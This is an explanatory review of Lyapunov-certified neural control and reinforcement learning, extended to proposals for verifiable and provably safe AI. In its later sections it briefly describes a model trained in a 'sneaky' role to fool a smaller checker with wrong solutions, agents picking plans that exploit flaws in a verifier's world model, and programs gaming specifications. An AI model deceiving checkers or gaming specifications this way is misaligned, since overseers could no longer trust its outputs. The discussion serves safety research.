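| 99% | −1.9x | 0.1 | 4.66 | 10% |
| 100% | −2x | 0 | 5.00 | 18% |

A certificate raises the lowest achievable cost only when it rules out the policy that would otherwise be best. A proof of stability needs only some κ above zero, so for this plant it doesn't raise that cost. The slow controller from the earlier retraining example, u = −1.05x, also makes V fall at every step, but its cost is 21.6x², five times the optimum. The certificate doesn't cause this higher cost, since it also allows the best controller.

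The choice of V can also make the constraint bind. For the earlier map from (x1, x2) to (0.5 x1 + 2 x2 + u, 0.5 x2), V = x1² + 8 x2² decreases without any input. If V is the squared distance from the origin, the controller has to apply an input of magnitude greater than 1.13 at (0, 1) to make V decrease.

In some tasks, a controller performs better if it can temporarily move in the wrong direction. Perkins and Barto's restricted pendulum agent had to raise the energy at every decision, which is why it was slower than the others. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) notes a similar conflict in path tracking, where a policy that minimizes long-run error may overshoot early and so violate exponential stability.

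A different kind of certificate can bound the cost itself. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses separate certificates for stability and performance. The performance condition is, in essence,

cost + βV(x') ≤ V(x),

where β is a discount factor. Adding up this inequality along a trajectory shows that the total discounted cost is at most V at the starting state. With β = 1, the smallest quadratic V for u = −1.05x is 21.6x², so this certificate reveals the poor performance that an ordinary Lyapunov function hides.

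With a smaller β, the performance condition doesn't guarantee stability. For β = 0.2, V = 2.24x² satisfies it even under the policy for which the state grows by 38 percent per step. An engineer who needs both guarantees therefore has to check both conditions. If the check fails after training, *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* suggests retraining with a penalty on the violation. The penalty is a heuristic, but the final check is valid however the controller was trained.

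### Reinforcement learning with a stability term

Several reinforcement learning methods add a Lyapunov term to an ordinary algorithm, so researchers can compare policies trained with and without the term. These methods train policies towards stability but do not prove that the policies are stable.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, introduced LAC, an algorithm that trains a critic L to match a sum of future costs. It then trains the policy so that L falls, on average over recorded transitions, by at least a fixed multiple of the average cost. According to their theorem, this inequality alone implies stability, though they describe the guarantee as asymptotic in the number of data points.

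The inequality restates the theorem's conclusion instead of providing an easier test for it. The theorem averages the change in L over the system's long-run distribution, where the mean of L is the same before and after a step. The average change is therefore zero, and the inequality can hold only if the average cost is already zero. Averaging along a trajectory also reveals little about whether L rises at particular states, because the changes add up to the last value of L minus the first.

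Over ten training runs per task, LAC and SAC reached similar total costs on a cartpole, a running robot, a reaching arm and a swimmer. On a simulated gene network, SAC sometimes failed to find a working policy, while LAC converged in every run. The stability term did not visibly reduce performance on these tasks, but LAC also replaces SAC's usual objective, so the comparison does not isolate the term's effect.

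In *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, Gill and Constantiescu (2025) keep the usual objective and add a penalty that applies only where the Lyapunov function L fails to fall at a chosen minimum rate. Their L depends on both state and action. To measure its change, they evaluate L at the next state with the action the current policy would choose there, which lets them reuse data from earlier policies.

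On a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly from some positions, the modified SAC earned the highest reward of five algorithms and needed the fewest training steps. On a quadrotor with 13 state variables, the modified PPO did slightly better than plain PPO. The modified PPO also learned faster than POLYC and matched its final reward. POLYC is the PPO variant with a learned Lyapunov critic from *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021). Gill and Constantiescu's plots show some states where L rises, and they acknowledge that their method lacks theoretical support.

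Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, compared five algorithms on six tasks. Their own method extends SAC with a Lyapunov function that should shrink exponentially over windows of up to 20 steps. They trained each algorithm five times, kept the best policy, and ran it from 100 fixed starting states. The table shows how many trajectories came within 0.01 of the target.

| Task | SAC | PPO | LAC | POLYC | MSACL |
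|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | 74% | 0% | 78% | 69% | 98% |
| Ducted fan | 95% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-link arm | 67% | 48% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Car tracking | 85% | 85% | 17% | 90% | 99% |
| Quadrotor tracking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Adding a stability term does not always improve performance. On car tracking, LAC succeeded far less often than SAC. On the oscillator, where every algorithm succeeded, LAC took an average of 169 steps to come within 0.01 of the target, compared with 68 for SAC, and its mean reward was 21.2, compared with 32.3. Part of this gap may arise because LAC was trained on a cost function that ignored control effort and the reward's bonus for staying very close to the target.

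MSACL's advantage could also have more than one cause. Each update draws 256 sequences of several transitions, whereas SAC normally draws single transitions, so MSACL's critic trains on much more data per update. When Zhang and colleagues cut the sequence length to one, the success rate on the pendulum fell to 77 percent, close to SAC's 74 percent. But in their equations, a length of one also removes the stability terms. Running SAC on the longer sequences would separate the effect of the extra data from that of the stability terms.

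### Slower but more reliable navigation

The clearest loss of speed appears in robot navigation. In *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) trained a Lyapunov function V and a second network that predicts V after a given action. The policy learned to earn reward and to choose actions with a low predicted V. In training without obstacles, it earned more reward in fewer steps than PPO and TD3, another common algorithm, on all four simulated robots.

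Across 100,000 transitions per robot, V was positive and falling on 97.1 to 99.7 percent with joint training, and on 93.5 to 99.4 percent when V was fitted after the policy had been trained. The gap was largest on the quadruped, which has 58 state variables, where joint training reduced violations from 6.5 to 2.4 percent. These are sampled checks, and every robot still had violations.

For navigation, a planner supplies waypoints around hazardous zones. A monitor encloses the sublevel set of V that contains the robot's current state in a circle, and moves the robot's immediate goal so that the circle avoids the hazards. In the comparison below, which uses the easiest maps, the TD3 policy follows waypoints from the same planner.

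| Robot | Reached the goal: TD3 | Reached the goal: Lyapunov | Mean steps: TD3 | Mean steps: Lyapunov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping robot | 73% | 99% | 202 | 235 |
| Point robot | 72% | 96% | 410 | 522 |
| Car | 59% | 100% | 444 | 417 |
| Quadruped | 77% | 95% | 118 | 252 |

Xiong and colleagues attribute the extra steps to the monitor, which allows only small circles in narrow passages and so makes the robot cautious. The Lyapunov term in training may therefore not be the cause. The step counts probably average only the runs that reached the goal. If so, they also favour TD3, because they leave out difficult maps on which it failed.

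### Why a stability term can improve the result

A constraint cannot improve the best achievable value of the training objective, because an unconstrained learner could choose the same policy. If adding a stability term raises the reward, the learner without that term must have failed to find the best policy available to it. This can easily happen with limited training, and Xiong and colleagues argue that their Lyapunov function helps by providing an additional training signal.

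A Lyapunov constraint can also lower the undiscounted cost of a policy optimized with discounting. For x' = 2x + u, the optimal policy with a discount factor of 0.5 multiplies the state by 0.72 at each step and has an undiscounted cost of 5.47x². Requiring V = x² to fall by 85.4 percent per step raises the discounted cost but lowers the undiscounted cost to 4.236x². The constraint therefore helps an engineer who used the discount only to make learning easier.

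A faster decrease can also protect against errors in the plant model. Suppose the real plant is x' = 2.5x + u. The controller u = −1.618x, which is optimal for the assumed plant, then has a cost of 16.3x², while u = −2x has a cost of 6.7x². If the model is right, the second controller's cost is 18 percent higher than the first's. The first controller also has the lower cost if the real plant is less unstable than the model.

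Han and colleagues report that LAC was more robust than SAC in simulation. After discarding SAC's failed training runs, they changed the cartpole's pole length and the gene network's parameters. LAC kept tracking accurately, while SAC failed in all the altered environments. In another cartpole test, they trained policies with L matched to the sum of costs over different horizons, from 5 steps to infinity. The policies had similar training costs, but the pole fell more often after a sudden push under those with longer horizons.

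In *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function against an adversary that changes the plant. They compared the controller with a reinforcement learning policy trained against an adversary and with robust model predictive control. In simulation, their controller stabilized the system in all four main tasks, while both alternatives failed on a two-link pendulum. It also stabilized an ordinary pendulum at control intervals from 0.001 to 0.1 seconds, whereas the reinforcement learning policy was sensitive to the interval.

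The 2019 method, which used the Lyapunov loss without an adversary, failed on several disturbed tasks, so the loss alone was not enough. Wei and colleagues generated their worst-case tests with the same adversary they used in training, which may have favoured their controller. But the controller also did well under random disturbances larger than those in training.

*ContractionPPO* (2026) reports lower tracking error than plain PPO in hardware tests of a walking robot on a moving platform. It uses a contraction metric instead of a Lyapunov function, so the result supports the idea that stability training can help but doesn't show that Lyapunov functions do.

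### Two certified controllers with a fourfold difference

Abdelgawad and colleagues also measure how well their certified controllers perform with and without pre-training, which rewards fast convergence as well as a falling V. They run each controller from 5,000 starting states on the network model of the plant.

| System | Mean settling time without pre-training | With pre-training | Mean effort without pre-training | With pre-training |
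|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60.6 s | 13.8 s | 9,117 | 2,105 |
| Path-following unicycle | 4.09 s | 1.35 s | 355 | 101 |

Every trajectory converged in both cases, so the faster controllers did not lose coverage. On the pendulum, the faster controller saves effort mostly by settling sooner. Effort is the sum of input sizes until the state is within 0.001 of the target, and mean effort divided by mean settling time is about 150 per second for both controllers.

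The solver loop only corrects violations of the decrease condition, so it can preserve much of the performance from pre-training. A controller certified without a performance objective may therefore be needlessly slow. But Abdelgawad and colleagues compare two certified controllers, and the faster one could still be slower than an unconstrained policy.

### Which starting states the controllers cover

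Reinforcement learning policies for pendulum swing-up act over the whole state space, and those that Long and colleagues tested passed sampling-based checks. Formal proofs for trained policy networks on comparable tasks have covered less of the state space. For example, Yin and colleagues' proof covers an ellipse of states around the upright position.

The published areas do not show how much certification reduces coverage, because the experiments use motors of different strengths. Long and colleagues' motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly and has to swing it up, whereas in most of the joint training experiments even the "small" torque limit is enough to lift it directly from any position. With the stronger motor, even a certificate that covers a large area does not have to account for repeated swings away from the target.

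The boxes also differ, and the one usually used in the joint training experiments includes the same physical positions several times. A swing-up policy may also bring the pendulum upright after an extra full turn, which is a success at the task but a failure to converge under a certificate whose only target is an angle of zero.

A small certified region doesn't show that the controller fails elsewhere. In simulation, Yang and colleagues' quadrotor with lidar reached its target from most of the uncertified states. The lack of a proof for those states matters for deployment, but the controller can still handle them. To measure a loss of ability, a study has to simulate the certified policy and its baseline from the same states, including states outside the certified region.

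### A direct comparison with unconstrained policies

The formal stability studies described earlier seldom report how well a policy performs when the same learner trains it without the certificate. Perkins and Barto's pendulum experiment is a partial exception, but the learner it restricts chooses among hand-designed controllers.

*Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares training with and without certification on a robot arm that learns how stiffly to resist being pushed while it hands over an object. With certification, the training cost fell steadily and the stability condition held at every iteration. Without certification, the cost also converged, but the condition eventually failed, so a falling cost was poor evidence of stability. On the real arm, the uncertified policy followed unstable trajectories and caused collisions.

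A fair test would fix the plant, input limits, time step, starting states and cost function, then train an unconstrained policy several times. It would first try to certify those policies as they are. If one can be certified over the required region, certification has not reduced control performance. If none can, joint training could start from the same policies and keep the original cost in its objective, with κ rising gradually, as in the scalar example, to show where the constraint begins to bind.

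Estimates of how much performance certification sacrifices should account for network size. Many certified controllers have eight units per layer, while Zhang and colleagues' policies have two layers of 256. Testing an unconstrained policy with eight units per layer would show how much performance is lost from the smaller network alone.

Results should report failures separately from running cost. On Zhang and colleagues' pendulum, SAC's mean reward of −544 combines 74 successful trajectories with 26 failures. On the two-link arm, SAC came within 0.01 of the target in 37 steps on average, compared with 41.5 for MSACL, but SAC's average excludes the third of starting states from which it never got that close. A paired comparison would measure cost, effort and settling time only on states from which both policies succeed, and would report separately the states from which only one succeeds.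 Computing time should include failed runs and the tuning of both methods.

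## Designing learned systems for verifiability outside control

Certified training made neural controllers much faster to verify because it shaped each controller to suit the proof. Some researchers argue that AI systems in general should be built this way, with developers designing a system so that it can be proved to have certain properties, instead of training it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

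The idea of designing learned systems to be verifiable is older than most of the control results. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that engineers should be able to verify the designs of AI systems, particularly modular designs in which guarantees about each component combine into a guarantee about the whole system. Later proposals differ over whether the proof should cover the trained model, the system around it, or only the model's outputs.

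### Three versions of the proposal

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) start from the three inputs a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. In a stability proof, these are the policy, the plant and the Lyapunov conditions. All three are hard to write down for learned systems, and Seshia and colleagues suggest that "design for verification" may make the task easier. One of their main techniques is the counterexample-guided loop that Chang and colleagues later used for control.

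They think it will be difficult, if not impossible, to build systems that are correct by construction for applications such as autonomous driving, so they would also add runtime checks and a simpler verified controller that can take over.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further, calling provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. In their view, networks are good at learning because gradients guide the search, but once a network has found an algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as well. An AI would write that code together with a proof that a small, trusted program can check. They add that creating the code and proof together is often better than proving finished code, which is also the argument for training a controller together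 with its certificate.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated tool extracted an algorithm, as Python code, from a network that had learned to add numbers. The verification language Dafny then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Unlike addition, a language model's command of English may have no short program, and code extracted from such a model could be as hard to verify as the network.

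*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The framework doesn't depend on how developers made the AI. A verifier can approve a single output, such as a program, even if nobody understands the model that wrote it. Guaranteed safe AI therefore doesn't strictly require a model trained to be checkable, though the paper also recommends using formal methods during training.

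"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that cause failures, ranks at 4. Strong guarantees start at 8, where the verifier can bound how much it has not yet covered. A stability proof from α,β-CROWN would rank at 9. The paper has a separate scale for specifications, which goes up to 7. The same proof would rank only at 3 on that scale, because it covers one limited property that someone wrote by hand.

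### What certified control had to work with

The stability proofs had several advantages that other learned systems may lack.

| | Certified control | A program written by an AI | A language model or agent in open use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Known equations | The rules of the programming language, with assumptions about inputs | Depend on people and outside systems |
| Specification | V falls at every step | Sometimes short, such as "same results as the old program" | No agreed formal definition of harm |
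| Target | An equilibrium | Termination with a correct result | Usually none |
| Dimensions | Mostly 2 to 13 | Often unlimited inputs, which a proof by induction can cover | Thousands of words of context |
| Network to verify | Often eight units per layer | None, only the code | Billions of parameters |

Language models are too large for the control methods to be applied directly. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts. Branch-and-bound would have to check huge groups of these prompts at once, with bounds that stay tight through billions of parameters.

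Faster verifiers would not solve the problem of missing dynamics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically, which means that the world model includes a set of possible behaviours and the verifier must show that the system is safe under all of them. Seshia and colleagues warn that for a car in city traffic, such a broad model is likely to produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless. Yin and colleagues' test has the same weakness on a small scale, since outputs that the network never produces can lead it to reject a stable controller. For a chatbot, the set would have to include users who misuse harmless answers, and a strict rule against harm might then pass only a chatbot that never answers.

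**Specifications.** Whether a chatbot follows a rule never to give harmful advice depends on facts about the person asking. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a weaker rule, that it must never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this requires a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. Measurable substitutes for harm can also fail once a system optimizes against them.

Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole system instead of its learned part. Recognizing a pedestrian is hard to define formally, but requiring a car to keep a minimum distance from every object is easy. This simplifies the specification but doesn't make the proof much easier, because the verifier still has to connect camera images to distances. Even a short specification can go wrong in practice, as Wu and colleagues' faulty check for the PVTOL aircraft showed.

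### Training for checkability and its price

The closest parallel to certified training for stability is in image classification. The property there is that changing each pixel by up to a set amount cannot change the classifier's answer, and training reduces guaranteed bounds on the violation. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reported results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, the classifier was right on about 80 percent of unchanged images and provably right on about 63 percent under every allowed change. For changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to about 53 and 35 percent.

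Ordinary classifiers exceed 95 percent accuracy on unchanged images from the same set. The difference overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof, because the ordinary networks are usually larger and training for robustness lowers accuracy even without that requirement. Still, the loss is large for such a modest guarantee. The control studies have not shown a comparable loss, but few of them compared performance with that of an unconstrained policy.

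The evidence from language models is weaker because the checker is itself a learned model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. The strong model earned reward for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The checker then trained on both kinds of solution, so the sneaky ones served the same purpose as counterexamples.

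Over repeated rounds, the checker became harder to fool, and people with limited time also judged the helpful solutions more accurately. Training only for correct answers reached higher accuracy but made the solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. Their result supports training for checkability, but a learned checker can still accept a convincing wrong solution, whereas a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

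Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) obtained proofs about transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers, then compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on every input. With 64 possible numbers in each position, there are about 17 million inputs for four positions and about 10¹⁸ for ten. Shorter proofs require understanding how the network finds the largest number.

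Gross and colleagues had difficulty because small unexplained errors add up in a worst-case bound, even if they mostly cancel in the real network. The two cancelling ReLU units in the certified training example had the same problem, and training on the bound fixed it. Gross and colleagues proved properties of networks after ordinary training, so their experiment doesn't show whether training on the bound could also shrink these errors in a transformer.

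### ARIA's move from models to tools

The largest practical test of guaranteed safe AI, the *Safeguarded AI* programme, has moved away from training special models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme, which has a budget of £59 million, according to its page. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

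In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine learning phase. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. The programme later also dropped its planned second phase of applications to physical systems. ARIA says that rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

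*Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis that Ammann published in May 2026 as the new director, reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects, including work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA opened a further call for proposals on 4 September 2026, with a first cut-off at the end of October.

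These decisions are weak evidence about whether a general model can be made verifiable, because the programme now aims mostly to verify what AI produces. There is some precedent for that aim in HACMS, an earlier American programme that Ammann cites. Its verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. But people wrote those proofs, and she notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. The programme has yet to show whether AI can change this for large systems.

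### Is a proof necessary, and is it possible?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety without proof is unstable. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. The argument is valid for a fully specified finite machine, where one could in principle check every state. However, it shows only that a safe machine has a proof, and that proof may be far too long to find. Failing to find one is not evidence of a flaw, just as a verifier timing out does not show that a controller is unstable.

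They are more optimistic about the search than this suggests, because people can divide programs into parts. If the number of candidate proofs doubles with each added symbol, a 40-symbol proof has about a trillion candidates, while two 20-symbol proofs have about two million in total. This works for software with natural parts, but it is less clear how to divide a trained network, whose units all affect one another.

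A more basic objection is that a proof applies to a model of the world, and the model may be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" AGI is feasible and notes that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. The problem is more immediate in biology, where Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that screens DNA orders and rejects sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. Such a system requires a model relating molecular structure to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that proposals of this kind require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

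Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 guarantees only a 37 percent chance of safety, and a 99 percent guarantee needs an ε of about 0.00001. Someone also has to justify ε for the situations that the agent will create. An agent that searches for plans the verifier approves may tend to choose ones that lead to situations where the model is wrong.

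They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need an accurate understanding of the world to carry out dangerous plans reliably. But people might not be able to understand or verify such a model. A proof also requires accurate predictions for every case it covers, not just along the path a plan takes.

Their third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. A monitor can test explicit assumptions while the system runs and hand control to a backup when one of them fails. A backup can slow a self-driving car to a stop, but it may have no such option with a software agent that has already sent a message or deleted a file.

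Specifications can never list everything people care about, but partial ones can still be valuable. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The synthesizer avoids much of Hatfield-Dodds's objection if it only checks sequences against a list, but it would then miss dangerous sequences not on it.

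Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but he objects to treating it as a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks replacing generally capable AI with verified tools would be uncompetitive. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from replacing a network with equivalent code, but their evidence so far comes from small algorithms, so the objection still stands for general models.

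### What carries over from control

The best-supported lesson is that training against a checker can make checking easier. This holds for controllers and image classifiers checked by formal proof, and for written solutions checked by a learned model. The control results also show that a certificate can be harder to check than to find, contrary to a common assumption. Ammann, for example, describes Lyapunov functions as the standard example of a certificate that is far easier to check than to find. For Yang and colleagues' quadrotor, checking was harder than finding, and it became easy only after Shi and colleagues trained for it.

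The structure of a Lyapunov proof also carries over to programs. After each pass of a loop that adds up a list, the running total equals the sum of the items read so far, and the number of unread items has fallen by one. The first fact is an invariant. It holds throughout the run, just as a trajectory stays in its certified region. The second fact shows that the loop ends, because the count cannot fall below zero. Users of the Dafny verifier often have to supply such facts by hand, but an AI that writes the loop could supply them with the code.

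Dalrymple expects proof checkers to provide a better training signal than tests, because a proof has to cover all cases and is much harder to game. But a program can still meet a specification without doing what people intended. If the specification requires only that a sorting program return a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Joint training had the same problem when a tiny certified region was enough to satisfy the loss. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

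Lyapunov stability applies to the general behaviour of a language model only as an analogy. A conversation can be described as a trajectory, and honesty as a region it should not leave. But a verifier cannot prove that the conversation stays in that region without a formal definition of the region and a model of how the conversation changes, and making the language model easier to verify would not provide either.
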